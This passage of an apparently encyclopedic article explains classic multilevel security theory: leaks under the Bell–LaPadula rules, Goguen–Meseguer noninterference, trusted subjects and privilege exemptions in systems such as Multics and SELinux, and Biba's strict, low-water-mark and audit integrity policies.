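3. It releases the Secret file and asks to lower its current level to Unclassified. The rule allows this, because the only files it still has open are Unclassified.
4. It checks which of the eight files it has open and so recovers the bits.
5. It writes them into an Unclassified file, where anyone may read them.

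Every state during Tasker's leak satisfies the three properties. Knowles had warned that a program could carry text down to a lower level in its own memory. Erasing that memory at every change of level would not stop Tasker's leak, because the program keeps the bits in b, the system's list of open files.

McLean found the idea of lowering a program's current level hard to interpret. If programs retain no information, the star-property is too strict, because a program that has closed its Secret files could safely write to an Unclassified one. If they do retain information, letting them lower their level is dangerous. The only interpretation that made sense to him was that programs retain information until their current level changes.

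The second leak uses the rule for changing an object's level. The Trojan horse is again working at Secret, and it raises the second and eighth Unclassified files to Confidential. The rule permits this if nobody is using the files, because the change is an upgrade and the Trojan horse's own level dominates the new one. A confederate with only a Confidential clearance then finds out which files have changed, for instance by trying to open all eight while working at Unclassified. The system will refuse the second and the eighth. Eight bits of Secret information have reached someone without a Secret clearance, although no file's contents have moved.

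One possible remedy is to forbid changing the level of any file that a subject has open. This does not stop the second leak, because the Trojan horse can use files that nobody has open. It does fix a different flaw in the same rule, which Rushby credits to T. Taylor. Suppose a trusted program is copying one Confidential file into another. Partway through, a second subject raises the source file to Secret and puts Secret material into it. The trusted program then copies this material into the Confidential file, because its designers did not expect a label to change during a copy.

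Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, traced the leaks in the rules to a common cause. The model controls the flow of information only through what it counts as objects. It does not count the list of current accesses or the table of levels, although both store information that programs can change and detect.

### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined one group of users as *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This definition does not mention files or modes of access.

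To state this precisely, let w be a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gives it. Let out(u, w) be the output that user u sees after the machine has processed w. Let purge(w, G) be what remains of w after deleting every command given by a member of the group G. Then G is noninterfering with u if, for every sequence w,

out(u, w) = out(u, purge(w, G)).

For multilevel security, G contains every user whose level is not dominated by u's level. If Harry is a Confidential user, the machine must show him the same output it would have shown if the Secret and Top Secret users had never used it.

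This test compares two histories of the machine, so nobody can apply it by examining states one at a time. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the related point that security properties, unlike ordinary safety properties, are not just bans on certain behaviours.

The definition rules out the reversed star-property. Suppose Dick types a number into a Secret file, and a program running at Secret copies it into an Unclassified file that Harry reads. If we delete the commands given at Secret, Harry's output changes, so the system doesn't meet the definition.

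System Z fails in the same way if Dick types the secret and Harry asks to read it. But this counts as a failure only if the policy uses the levels that Dick and Harry had at the start. If it used System Z's own labels, everyone would be Unclassified after the first request, and the policy would no longer require any users to be kept apart. Goguen and Meseguer allowed levels to change, but their method requires the policy to include the consequences explicitly. One of their example policies has a command that irrevocably drops its user to the lowest level.

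The test also detects the leak through upgraded files, because Harry could have opened all eight if the Trojan horse had given no commands. Applying the test to Tasker's leak takes more care, because one program works at two levels. If we treat the program's Secret and Unclassified commands as coming from different users, the test detects this leak too, because deleting the Secret commands changes the list of open files that the program finds when it works at Unclassified.

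Noninterference also has gaps. McLean (1990) pointed out in *Security Models and Information Flow* that it protects only what high-level users put into the system. A machine that generates cryptographic keys may turn an unclassified starting number into a secret key. It could then print every key on an Unclassified terminal and still satisfy noninterference, because there are no high-level commands to delete. By the same reasoning, System Z could show Harry any Secret file that was on the machine from the start. McLean's remedy was to treat the key-generating program itself as a high-level input.

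In other respects, noninterference is too strict for most systems. It forbids a message about how much storage is left, for example, because the amount may depend on what Secret users have stored. McLean observed that designers usually allow such messages and monitor the flow of information, because removing the messages would slow the system down too much.

He also doubted the common belief that noninterference and the Bell–LaPadula model are equivalent. Suppose an Unclassified user can order the machine to copy a Secret file into a Top Secret one without seeing either. Noninterference permits this because the user learns nothing. On the usual reading of the Bell–LaPadula model, the copy command needs read access to the Secret file, so the system must refuse the command.

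### Conditions under which the rules are enough

The Bell–LaPadula model does not formally define reading or writing. McLean noted that if someone interpreted "read" as a relation that never holds between any program and any file, every flow of information would satisfy the model. Rushby closed this gap by taking the assumptions about observing and altering that he had spelled out in 1986 and stating them formally as conditions on the reference monitor.

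Rushby also assumed that each user works at one fixed level, that each object has a fixed level, and that the access tables never change. Under these assumptions, he proved that a system enforcing simple security and the star-property satisfies noninterference.

Suppose a command by user u changes an object o that user v can observe. The star-property gives level(o) ≥ level(u), and simple security gives level(v) ≥ level(o). By transitivity, level(v) ≥ level(u), so the policy allows u to affect v. So if the policy forbids a user to affect v, that user never changes anything v can observe.

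Now suppose the policy does allow u to affect v. Any new value that u's command stores depends only on objects that u can observe, and v can observe all of those too, again by transitivity. So what v can observe after the command depends only on the command and on what v could observe before it.

The proof compares a full sequence of commands with the purged one. The deleted commands do not affect what v can observe, and each remaining command has the same effect on what v can observe in both runs, so by induction v sees the same output at the end. Like the proof of the Basic Security Theorem, this is an induction over states, but its conclusion is about what users see. It also fails if someone reverses the star-property, because level(u) ≥ level(o) and level(v) ≥ level(o) do not determine how the levels of u and v compare.

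The result does not cover systems with commands that change labels or access tables. Rushby advised verifying each of these commands separately, by proving that it changes nothing visible to users whom the policy protects from it. The two Multics rules that change levels would fail this check.

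## Which programs may break the no-write-down rule?

Under the star-property, information can stay at its level or move up, but not down. People who handle secrets sometimes have to move information down, so every working multilevel system has some programs that may do so. Bell and LaPadula called these programs *trusted subjects* and exempted them from the star-property.

### Jobs that need an exemption

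A document may become less sensitive over time, or its author may have classified it too highly. *Downgrading* gives it a lower level without changing its contents. *Sanitising* removes the sensitive parts so that the rest can have a lower level. Landwehr described both as normal parts of handling classified paper documents, with responsibility shared between the document's author and a security officer.

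Computers can increase the need for downgrading. ADEPT-50, the Pentagon's time-sharing system, gave each new file the highest rank and all the compartments of the files the job had opened since login. If a user read one Secret file and then typed a lunch invitation, the system labeled the invitation Secret. Landwehr warned that routine overclassification would probably lead to routine downgrading, which would make a mistake or a deliberate leak harder to spot.

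Several other jobs also move information down:

- *Printing.* A print server that runs at Top Secret can read every file, but whenever it prints a Confidential file as a Confidential document, it writes down.
- *Backup.* A program running at the highest level may copy every file to a tape labelled at that level without breaking any rule. To put a Confidential file back from that tape, it has to write down.
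- *Repair.* After a crash, Multics might find that its two stored copies of a file's label disagreed. It then blocked access to the file until an administrator, using special privileges, had sorted out the labels.
- *Replies.* An Unclassified user may send a query up to a Secret database, but the answer has to come down. Even a bare acknowledgement reveals something about the higher system.

### The exemption in the formulas

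In Rushby's version of the model, simple security applies to all subjects, but the star-property applies only to those that are not trusted.

A trusted program with a Secret clearance may therefore copy a Secret file into an Unclassified one, but it may not open a Top Secret file. The discretionary property still applies to it.

The definition doesn't limit which subjects can be in T. If T is empty, no subject can write down. If T contains every subject, the star-property restricts nothing, yet the system can still meet Bell and LaPadula's definition of security. Knowing that a system meets the definition is therefore not enough to tell how much it restricts writing down, because that also depends on which programs are in T.

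According to Landwehr, a trusted subject is one that can be relied on not to compromise security even when its accesses violate the star-property. "Trusted" here describes the program, not the person running it. Biba's sense of the word is unrelated: trusted data is data of high integrity.

### What someone has to show about the program

The model cannot show that a program deserves its exemption. A state may record that a program has a Secret report open for reading and an Unclassified summary open for writing, but not what the program writes. A sanitiser that removes the names of agents and one that copies them into the summary produce the same triples in b. To tell them apart, someone must first write down what the program may release, which differs from one program to the next, and then examine the program itself.

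*A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (Williams 1992), the US government guide known as the Aqua Book, stresses that an exemption is "not a license to violate policy". The aim is to rule out abuse of the exemption, which usually takes much less than proving the whole program correct. For a terminal server, which handles input at several levels, someone must show that each user has a protected path to the system's security software and that nothing crosses between that path and any other channel. For a print server, a similar requirement would be that every page carries the label of the file it came from and that no text from one job appears in another.

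A sanitiser is harder to check, because whether a text is still secret depends on what it means. Landwehr doubted that anyone could write a completely general sanitising program, but he expected automatic methods for highly formatted information within a few years. A program can delete the coordinates from every record in a table, but judging whether a paragraph of prose gives away the same location is much harder. If a person makes that judgement, the proof can still show that the program presents the whole text to the reviewer and releases exactly what the reviewer approved.

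This last requirement restricts the order of events, since the review must come before the release and nobody may change the text in between. Williams noted that requirements on administrators' programs often have this form and designers may need locks to keep events in order. The Bell–LaPadula properties, by contrast, are conditions on one state at a time.

Developers could still prove that an exempt program obeyed part of the model. Landwehr describes an example from KSOS, a secure operating system compatible with Unix. Its developers split one of their conditions on information flow into two parts, one for simple security and the other for the star-property. A function exempt from the star-property still had to pass the checks for simple security.

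### Taylor's case: a label changes during a copy

In 1984 T. Taylor described how a trusted program that does its own job properly can still leak a secret because of what another subject does. The previous section mentioned this flaw in the Multics rule for changing an object's level. The rule lets subject q change the level of object o to L if four conditions hold:

1. current(q) ≥ level(o).
2. Either q is trusted or current(q) ≥ L ≥ level(o).
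3. Every subject that has o open for observation has a current level that dominates L.
4. The change does not cause a violation of the star-property.

Suppose two subjects are working at Secret, a trusted copying program and an untrusted editor. The copying program has file A open for reading and file B open for writing, and both files are Confidential.

1. The copier copies the first half of A into B.
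2. The editor asks to raise A to Secret. The first two conditions hold because the editor is working at Secret and the change is an upgrade to that level. The third holds because the copier, the only program reading A, is also working at Secret. The change causes no violation of the star-property either, so the system agrees.
3. The editor opens A for writing, which the labels now allow, and adds a Secret paragraph.
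4. The copier copies the second half of A, including the new paragraph, into B.
5. B is still Confidential, so a user with only a Confidential clearance can read the paragraph.

This can happen without anyone acting maliciously. The person using the editor may have raised the label because the new paragraph was Secret. The copier's designers may have proved, under the assumption that labels stay fixed while it runs, that it only copies between files of the same level.

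An untrusted copier would not have this problem. To write to B, it would have to work at Confidential. The third condition would then stop the editor from raising A, because a program working at Confidential would be reading A. The trusted copier is at risk because its exemption lets it work at Secret while writing to a Confidential file.

The remedy already mentioned, a ban on changing the level of open files, blocks the leak at step 2, but it protects the copier only while A stays open. If the copier closes A halfway through and reopens it, it has to compare the two labels again.

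### Trusted programs in Multics

The Air Force Data Services Center used Multics to process data up to Top Secret for Air Force headquarters and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. All users held at least a Secret clearance. According to MITRE's *A Security Compliance Study of the Air Force Data Services Center Multics* (1976), Multics enforced the star-property strictly on users' processes but relaxed it in some circumstances for its own trusted processes. Only the system security administrator could lower a file's level. Every printout carried a security banner that users could not suppress, and the centre classified all its backup tapes as Top Secret.

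MITRE stated that the relaxed rule never led to a security violation. However, the study compared the system's features with Defense Department requirements and did not prove that the trusted processes were correct.

The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report, Honeywell Information Systems, Multics MR11.0* (1986) lists seven separate privileges in Multics. Each privilege switched off the label checks for one kind of operation, such as opening files, examining directories or reading messages. One let an administrator access items that the system had blocked after a crash. The backup programs needed the privileges for files and directories, but not the one for communication channels.

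The evaluators found that the designers had defined these privileges less precisely than the ordinary access rules. A few central routines made the ordinary access decisions, but many programs checked privileges themselves. The evaluators did not think this was a problem, because only privileged processes used the privileges, but that reasoning is reassuring only if those processes are correct. The evaluators also wrote that subverted privileged processes could be used to subvert the core of the operating system, although this would take complex and deliberate programming.

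### Security kernels and the Guard

In the 1970s several projects tried to put a system's security checks into a small *security kernel*, which would implement the reference monitor. *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (Walker, 1980) lists efforts by MITRE, the University of California at Los Angeles, Honeywell, Ford Aerospace and the System Development Corporation. Such a kernel can enforce the star-property on ordinary programs, but somebody still has to downgrade documents. Landwehr reported in 1981 that military systems based on the model used trusted processes to get around its rules wherever an application required it. By then, developers had tried this only for relatively simple applications.

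One planned application was the Guard, a computer running KSOS that would sit between two ordinary database systems at different levels. In Walker's description it works as follows:

1. A user of the lower system sends a query, and the Guard passes it up.
2. The higher system sends a reply, which may contain information too secret for the lower system.
3. An operator or a program on the Guard sanitises the reply.
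4. The security kernel shows the result to a Security Watch Officer, who decides its classification.
5. If the lower system may hold information of that classification, the Guard forwards the reply. Otherwise it sends the reply back for more sanitising.

The two databases can remain untrusted because only the Guard, a small system between them, is exempt from the rule. But the officer can judge only what is visible in the reply. Landwehr notes that a program can hide information in its normal output, for example by varying the spacing between lines. A Trojan horse in the higher database could send a secret down this way inside a harmless-looking answer. To prevent this, the Guard would have to rebuild each reply in a fixed format, and even then the database could encode something in its choice of answers.

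### Landwehr's criticism

Landwehr's main complaint was that the model forbids many safe operations. Designers must therefore either accept severe limits on what their system can do or rely heavily on trusted processes. Downgrading, sanitising and reclassification all require trusted processes, and the model gives little guidance on which processes deserve trust. Landwehr suggested that designers might instead write a model for a particular application, including the operations its users need.

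Williams pointed out that a system's actual policy includes what its exempt programs do as well as what ordinary programs may do. If the model leaves out the exempt programs, readers may be unable to work out that policy from it. Analysing the model also gives weaker assurance, especially if the exempt programs interact a lot with ordinary ones.

Some designers left administrators' programs out of their models because only a few highly trusted people used those programs. Williams thought this a weak argument, since these people could also do more damage.

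### Ways to narrow an exemption

A designer can limit an exemption to a range of levels. Bell's version of the model, described earlier, does this with separate levels for viewing and altering. Williams gives the example of GEMSOS, an operating system that classes a process as single-level if its two labels are equal and multilevel if they differ. Suppose a print server may view nothing above Secret and alter nothing below Confidential. A bug could make it print Secret text in a Confidential document, but the server cannot leak Top Secret text or leak anything to an Unclassified document.

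Designers can also divide the exemption into separate named privileges, as Multics did. In the Army Secure Operating System (ASOS), a process had to obey the star-property unless it had a privilege called the "security-star-exemption". A process could hold an exemption only if the system's builders had marked it as eligible and its parent process had passed the exemption on. An exempt program could not make an ordinary editor exempt by starting it, because the editor was not eligible. Eligible processes ran with their exemptions only when they needed them.

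A list of named privileges also shows where to look for security problems. Williams recommended using the extent of a program's exemptions to decide how closely to model it.

Auditing can expose a program's abuse of its privileges afterwards, but it cannot prevent a leak. Multics logged every use of its privileges. A log is of little use if the administrator whose actions it records can edit it, so Williams suggested assigning the audit files to an artificial user called "auditor". Only specially designed programs could act for this user, and nobody could change the permissions on its files.

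SELinux, an access-control system built into the Linux kernel, still uses named exemptions in its multilevel policy. Each process has a low level, which serves as its current level, and a high level, which serves as its clearance. An ordinary process may read files at or below its current level and write only to files at exactly that level. The authors of a policy can exempt a type of process by giving it an attribute:

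| Attribute | What the process may do |
|---|---|
| `mlsfilereadtoclr` | read files up to its clearance |
| `mlsfileread` | read files at any level |
| `mlsfilewrite` | write to files at any level |
| `mlsfileupgrade` | raise a file's level |
| `mlsfiledowngrade` | lower a file's level |

A Bell–LaPadula trusted subject corresponds roughly to a process with both `mlsfilereadtoclr` and `mlsfilewrite`. The attribute `mlsfileread` goes further than the model allows, because it also lifts the simple security property. These attributes exempt a process only from the rules about levels. The process must still obey SELinux's separate rules about which types of process may use which types of file. For example, a print server with `mlsfilewrite` cannot write to the password file unless those rules also permit it.

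### Does the model still govern a system with many exemptions?

A system with dozens of trusted subjects, taken as a whole, no longer follows the Bell–LaPadula model in any useful sense. If even one trusted program can put Secret information in an Unclassified file, the star-property alone does not guarantee that this will never happen. The guarantee also depends on a separate argument about each trusted program, and one bad program can make it false.

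But the model still restricts all other programs, including most that users write or bring in from outside. No matter how many print servers are exempt, Harry's editor cannot leak a Secret file unless it can get a trusted program to copy it.

For this reason, the number of trusted subjects is a poor measure of the danger. Fifty print servers that only print correctly labelled pages do little harm to the policy, but one downgrading program that accepts requests from any other program defeats it, because Harry's editor could request that PRIVATE be downgraded to Confidential. A safe downgrader must accept requests only from an authorised person, over a path that no other program can imitate, and must show that person what it is about to release.

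A formal policy can also include the exempt programs. Rushby's 1992 paper on noninterference covers policies under which information may flow from Secret to a downgrader, and from the downgrader to Unclassified, but never directly from Secret to Unclassified. Someone can then prove that every downward flow passes through the downgrader, but that proof doesn't cover whether the downgrader releases the right information.

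## Why does integrity need its own labels and reversed rules?

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) uses a database of interstate transport routes to show that secrecy labels don't protect data from improper changes. Many programs can use the database, and most do nothing critical with it, but military logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. Almost no one should therefore be able to change it, even though everyone should be able to read it.

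No single security level achieves both. If the database is Unclassified, everyone may read it, but any subject working at Unclassified may also change it. Labeling it Top Secret is worse, because most users can no longer read the routes and the star-property lets subjects at every lower level overwrite the database. The stricter Multics rule would prevent the overwriting, but most of the people who need the routes still couldn't read them.

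An access matrix can express the requirement directly, by giving everyone permission to read and only a few people permission to write. Biba thought this gave limited protection, because anyone who could modify a Multics directory could also change the permissions for everything below it. A matrix also doesn't stop a Trojan horse that an authorised logistics officer runs.

### What Biba meant by integrity

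Biba defined integrity for a *subsystem*, a set of subjects and objects grouped by function or privilege. A subsystem has integrity if one can trust it "to adhere to a well-defined code of behavior". The definition does not require the code to be a good one. Biba compared this with a person of integrity, who acts consistently by some standard, whatever others think of it.

A program has integrity if it behaves as its creator intended. Biba assumed that someone outside the system had already established, for example by program verification, that the subsystem initially behaved properly. The access rules must then preserve that behavior by preventing improper modifications, which he called *sabotage*, but they cannot correct a program that was wrong from the start.

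Labels also cannot prevent most accidents. If an authorised program has a bug, it may write nonsense into a file it is allowed to change, and a check of labels will permit the write. Biba compared this to the monkey that eventually types *Hamlet*, because an error in a sufficiently privileged program will sooner or later produce an improper change. Labels can only limit the damage, by keeping the faulty program away from files that need more protection than it can offer.

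### Four kinds of threat

Biba classified threats by source and type. An external threat comes from another subsystem, and an internal one from the subsystem itself. A direct threat is a write to something that needs protection. An indirect threat works through data or code that the victim uses.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| External | One subsystem overwrites another's code or data. | One subsystem gets another to use a malicious subroutine. |
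| Internal | A program rewrites its own code. | A program overwrites its own code by mistake, because a stored memory address is wrong. |

Access rules do little against internal threats. A program usually needs to change some of its own data, and hardware that controls access to a whole file cannot distinguish good changes within the file from bad ones. Biba relied on verifying the program before it runs to address these threats.

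To stop an external direct attack, the system only has to compare the subject with the object it tries to write to. A planted subroutine is harder to stop. Suppose Harry writes a subroutine that finds the best route between two cities and puts it in a shared library. It works well, but when it is called by a logistics program that is allowed to change the route database, it also deletes a bridge. The comparison doesn't prevent this because the write comes from the logistics program, which has permission, rather than from Harry.

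According to the MITRE report, to recognise this attack a system has to determine at each access where the information originally came from and what path it took. Integrity labels remove the need to keep that history, because if the rules hold at every step, the system only has to compare two labels.

### Integrity levels and the three rules

An integrity level, like a security level, consists of a class and a set of compartments. Biba suggested reusing the class names Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, but ranking information by how much damage its unauthorised modification could do to national security. Compartments could separate applications such as logistics and budget control. The examples below use Low, Middle and High instead, to avoid confusion with the secrecy classes.

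Let il(x) be the integrity level of x, and let ≥ again mean "dominates". Biba's *strict integrity* policy has three rules:

1. *Observe.* Subject s may observe object o only if il(o) ≥ il(s).
2. *Modify.* Subject s may modify object o only if il(s) ≥ il(o).
3. *Invoke.* Subject s₁ may invoke subject s₂ only if il(s₁) ≥ il(s₂).

When people refer to the Biba model today, they usually mean this policy (Millen 2011, *Biba Model*), although Biba also proposed others that relax the first rule.

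The route database can now have the label High. Subjects at every class may read it, but only High subjects may change it. The modify rule blocks direct sabotage, since a Low program that Harry runs cannot write to the database. The observe rule guards against indirect sabotage by stopping High programs from reading anything less trustworthy than themselves.

Invoking a subject means requesting a service from it, for example by waking another process. The request changes what the other subject does next, so Biba treated invocation as a special case of modification. Without the third rule, a Low program could invoke a High program to change High files for it. The rule also restricts ordinary subroutine calls between subjects. Such a call takes two invocations, one to start the subroutine and one to return from it, so each subject must be allowed to invoke the other. Strict integrity allows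 this only if their levels are equal.

A larger set of compartments means more trust. Young's *Modeling Integrity* gives the example of a subject at (Low, {A, B}). It may read an object at (Low, {A, B, C}), whose level dominates its own, and it may write to one at (Low, {}). It may neither read nor write an object at (Low, {B, C}), because neither level dominates the other.

### Why running a program counts as reading it

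Unlike Bell and LaPadula, Biba treated execute access as equivalent to observing, because a subject that runs a program reads its instructions from a file. The observe rule therefore covers code as well as data.

This stops the logistics program from running Harry's subroutine, because the program is High and the subroutine is in a Low file. Someone can still run the subroutine from a Low process, which can read the route database and work out a route but cannot change the database. The only other way to use the subroutine is for somebody with authority over the labels to examine it and install it at High, which is an exception to the rules.

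If executing a file did not count as observing it, the High program could run the instructions in Harry's file with its own rights. The modify rule would allow every resulting write, because the subject making it would be High.

### No path leads upward

The three rules restrict single accesses, but sabotage may take several steps. Biba defined an *information transfer path* as a sequence of objects o₁, …, oₙ₊₁ and a sequence of subjects s₁, …, sₙ, such that each subject sᵢ observes oᵢ and modifies oᵢ₊₁. His theorem T3.2 says that if such a path exists under strict integrity, then

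il(o₁) ≥ il(oₙ₊₁).

To prove it, consider any step i. The observe rule gives il(oᵢ) ≥ il(sᵢ), and the modify rule gives il(sᵢ) ≥ il(oᵢ₊₁). Dominance is transitive, so il(oᵢ) ≥ il(oᵢ₊₁). Chaining these inequalities across all n steps gives the result.

Here is a path with three objects:

1. A planning program at Middle reads the High route database and writes a Middle timetable.
2. A newsletter program at Low reads the timetable and writes a Low bulletin.

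The levels along the path are High (database), Middle (planning program), Middle (timetable), Low (newsletter program) and Low (bulletin). They never rise.

Now suppose Harry puts a false report of a closed bridge in the bulletin and hopes it will reach the database through the timetable. A program that copies the report into the timetable must be Low to read the bulletin and at least Middle to write to the timetable. No program can be both, so the report cannot reach the timetable. Adding more intermediaries would not help, because the rules let information move only to an object at the same level or a lower one. For the same reason, information cannot pass between objects at incomparable levels.

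Biba's definition of a path leaves out invocation, but the theorem would still hold if paths included it. If sᵢ reads an object and then invokes a second subject that does the writing, the invoke rule adds another ≥ to the chain.

The proof depends on levels staying fixed. It uses the same il(sᵢ) when the subject reads and when it writes, so a program that could rise from Low to High in between could carry Harry's report up to High. Biba's definition of a mandatory policy rules out such changes for objects, because once someone sets an object's policy, it stays the same for as long as the object exists. This is close to what Bell later called strong tranquility. Biba also fixed the levels of subjects under strict integrity.

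### The mirror image of secrecy

Biba wrote the Bell–LaPadula rules in the same notation, simplified to give each subject a single security level. Here are the two sets of rules side by side.

| Access | Secrecy | Strict integrity |
|---|---|---|
| s observes o | level(s) ≥ level(o) | il(o) ≥ il(s) |
| s modifies o | level(o) ≥ level(s) | il(s) ≥ il(o) |
| s₁ invokes s₂ | level(s₂) ≥ level(s₁) | il(s₁) ≥ il(s₂) |

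Biba's integrity rules reverse every inequality in the Bell–LaPadula secrecy rules, so information can move only to equal or higher levels of secrecy and only to equal or lower levels of integrity. With its inequalities reversed, the proof of T3.2 also shows that the last object on a path is at least as secret as the first.

This relationship is called *duality*. Sandhu sees no fundamental difference between the two models, because placing high integrity at the top of a lattice is only a convention. Flipping the integrity lattice, so that Low dominates High, turns Biba's rules into the Bell–LaPadula rules. A system that can enforce one set of rules can therefore enforce the other with remapped labels.

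The two sets of rules still need separate labels. If a single label served both purposes, a subject could read an object only if their labels were identical, because each would have to dominate the other. The route database needs the label Unclassified for secrecy and High for integrity.

The reversal extends to directories. Under Bell's compatibility condition, secrecy levels never fall on the way down the directory tree. Biba required the opposite for integrity, so a directory's integrity level must dominate the level of everything directly below it. He required this because programs find a file through its path name. If Harry could edit the directory that lists the route database, he could make the database's name lead to a file of his own. Logistics programs would then open his file, even though the database itself was unchanged. Each directory on the path must therefore be at least as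 trustworthy as the file.

### Where the symmetry fails

The two models are mathematically symmetrical, but people assign their labels on different grounds. An object's security level depends on the harm that disclosure would do, and its integrity level on the harm that sabotage would do. Either level can be high while the other is low. The route database is public but critical. *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, gives the example of information from a spy, which may be highly secret but not very reliable.

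Biba proposed giving people integrity levels on much the same grounds as their security clearances. He thought that someone trusted not to disclose secrets was unlikely to sabotage data, and that rating the two kinds of trustworthiness separately was impractical. This reasoning is plausible for malice but less so for competence, since a discreet officer can still be careless with a database.

The spy's information also shows that an object's level can mean two things. The Purdue University slides distinguish the quality of the information in an object from the importance of the object. Biba's classes measure importance, because they rank objects by the damage that sabotage would cause. But the observe rule protects a High program only if High data is also good data. If a commander's plans depend on one spy's report, forging that report could do grave damage, so its importance calls for a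 High label. High programs may then read and rely on the report, although nobody knows whether the spy was right. The slides suggest that an object's quality should be at least as high as its importance. Whoever assigns the label has to check this, because none of Biba's three rules can.

A more basic difference is that a program must read a secret to leak it but can produce bad data without reading anything. Li, Mao and Zdancewic illustrate this in *Information Integrity Policies* with a function that should add two trusted numbers, a and b. A malicious programmer could make it return a − a, which is always 0. This breaks no rule about information flow, because the function has read only trusted data. If a and b were secrets, the same change would be harmless to secrecy, since 0 reveals nothing about them.

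The Bell–LaPadula rules can confine a program that nobody trusts. Biba's rules cannot turn an untrustworthy program into a source of High data, so people need a reason to believe that a program computes correctly before they give it the level High. This is why Biba had to assume initial correctness.

Li and colleagues propose treating everything returned by code from an untrusted source as tainted. Biba counts execution as observation, which has much the same effect because a subject that runs Low code must itself be Low and can write only to Low objects. Neither approach catches a mistake in a program that someone has wrongly approved as High.

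Even when every program works as intended, a correct label does not make data true. Shirey, in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, separates three properties that people call integrity:

- *Data integrity* means that the values have not changed.
- *Source integrity*, also known as Biba integrity, means that the data deserves trust because its sources and the procedures that handled it do.
- *Correctness integrity* means that the information is accurate and consistent.

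Suppose a trusted surveyor records a bridge's weight limit as 40 tonnes when the real limit is 4. The entry has source integrity, and it has data integrity as long as nobody alters it. A routing program at High will read the entry and send a 30-tonne truck over the bridge. If Harry then posts a correct warning in the Low bulletin, the observe rule will prevent the program from reading it.

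## How do Biba's strict, low-water-mark and ring policies differ?

Under strict integrity, a High program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself. Much of what a program needs is less trustworthy, such as messages from users or reports from other offices, and Biba regarded this loss of access as a drawback of the policy. The MITRE report therefore describes four alternatives that let a High program read Low data. Depending on the alternative, the system then lowers the program's level, lowers the levels of both the program and the files it writes, records the possible damage, or does nothing.

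### The high-water mark in ADEPT-50

The idea of a label that changes with use came from ADEPT-50, the Pentagon's time-sharing system, where it served secrecy. *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) explained how the system classified new files. Operations staff feared that automatic classification would overclassify files, while security officers feared that it would underclassify them. Weissman's solution relied on the fact that people make most new files from existing ones.

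For each job, the system kept a mark made of a rank R and a set of compartments K. If the job's e-th file had rank rₑ and compartments kₑ, the mark changed as follows:

R₀ = the lowest rank, and Rₑ = max(Rₑ₋₁, rₑ);
K₀ = the empty set, and Kₑ = Kₑ₋₁ ∪ kₑ.

Each new mark was the join of the old mark and the level of the file just opened. A new file took the current mark as its label. Weissman called this the *high-water mark*, after the bathtub ring that shows how high the water has been.

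Suppose a user opens a Confidential file, starts a new file of notes, and then opens a Secret file in the compartment CRYPTO. The system recomputed a new file's label when the job closed it, so the notes end up as Secret {CRYPTO}, even if the user had finished writing them before opening the Secret file. Weissman wrote that the scheme rarely underclassified files but tended to overclassify those created late in a job. Users could lower their job's clearance, but not below the mark.

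In ADEPT-50, the mark did not affect existing files. They kept their labels, and the system decided whether a job could open them by checking the job's clearance and the user's need to know. A Trojan horse could therefore copy a secret into an existing Unclassified file. Biba accepted this criticism, and in his own version the mark also determines what a program may write to.

### Programs that sink

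Biba's *low-water mark* policy for subjects has three rules:

1. *Observe.* Subject s may observe any object o. Its new level, il′(s), is the meet of il(s) and il(o).
2. *Modify.* Subject s may modify object o only if il(s) ≥ il(o).
3. *Invoke.* Subject s₁ may invoke subject s₂ only if il(s₁) ≥ il(s₂).

The last two rules are the same as under strict integrity, except that il(s) is now the subject's current level, which can fall but never rise. If the two levels in the first rule are comparable, their meet is the lower one. If they are incomparable, the subject falls to a level below both. For example, a program at (High, {logistics}) that reads a file at (High, {budget}) falls to (High, {}) and can no longer change files in either compartment.

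Like strict integrity, the low-water-mark policy guarantees that no path leads from an object to one at a higher level. In each step of a path, a subject sᵢ observes oᵢ and then modifies oᵢ₊₁. After the observation, il(oᵢ) ≥ il′(sᵢ), and this remains true until the modification because the subject's level cannot rise. The modify rule then requires the subject's level to dominate il(oᵢ₊₁), so il(oᵢ) ≥ il(oᵢ₊₁). Chaining these inequalities shows that the last object's level is no higher than the first's.

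The proof assumes that each access finishes before the next begins. A system that checks labels only when a program opens a file does not meet this assumption. A High program could open a High file for writing, read a Low file, which lowers the program's level, and then write to the High file it already had open. The system must therefore either check every write or withdraw write access when a program's level falls.

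Under this policy, a program can lock itself out of its own files. Suppose the High logistics program reads the Low bulletin to check for closed bridges. Its level then falls to Low, and it can no longer save its work to the route database. Biba saw no way to recover except to restart the program. The fault may also be hard to find, because the program fails only when it tries to save, which may be long after it read the bulletin. Under strict integrity, the system would have refused to open the bulletin, and the program could have continued at High without it.

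Calls between subjects can fail in a similar way. Suppose a High program calls a High subroutine that runs as a separate subject, and the subroutine reads a Low file. The subroutine's level drops to Low, and it can no longer return because a Low subject may not invoke its High caller.

### Files that sink too

Biba's variant for objects keeps the same observe rule but lets any subject modify any object. After subject s modifies object o, the object's new level, il′(o), is the meet of il(s) and il(o).

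The result about paths still holds if one compares the first object's level when a subject reads it with the last object's level after the final write, but it no longer protects the objects. Harry's Low program may overwrite the High route database, and the system then relabels the database Low. Biba wrote that the policy makes improper modifications apparent but does not prevent them. McLean's System Z satisfied the secrecy rules in much the same way, by relabelling.

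The levels of subjects and objects can only fall, and each fall can cause others. Suppose Harry's program adds a line to a shared log, which becomes Low. The logistics program reads the log when it starts and becomes Low. It then updates the route database, which becomes Low, and so does every program that later looks up a route. Biba expected careless programs to lower everything to the lowest level in use, and he judged the policy unsuitable for a computer system.

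Later summaries sometimes describe this variant differently. In the Purdue University slides, it relaxes only the rule on writing and keeps the strict ban on reading lower-integrity data. The slides describe the audit policy as lowering the integrity levels of both subjects and objects. In Biba's report, the object variant lowers both, and the audit policy uses a separate label.

### Recording possible damage

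That separate label is the *current corruption level*, cl. When s observes o, cl′(s) becomes the meet of cl(s) and cl(o). When s modifies o, cl′(o) becomes the meet of the same two values. The system never refuses access because of these labels, and integrity levels do not change.

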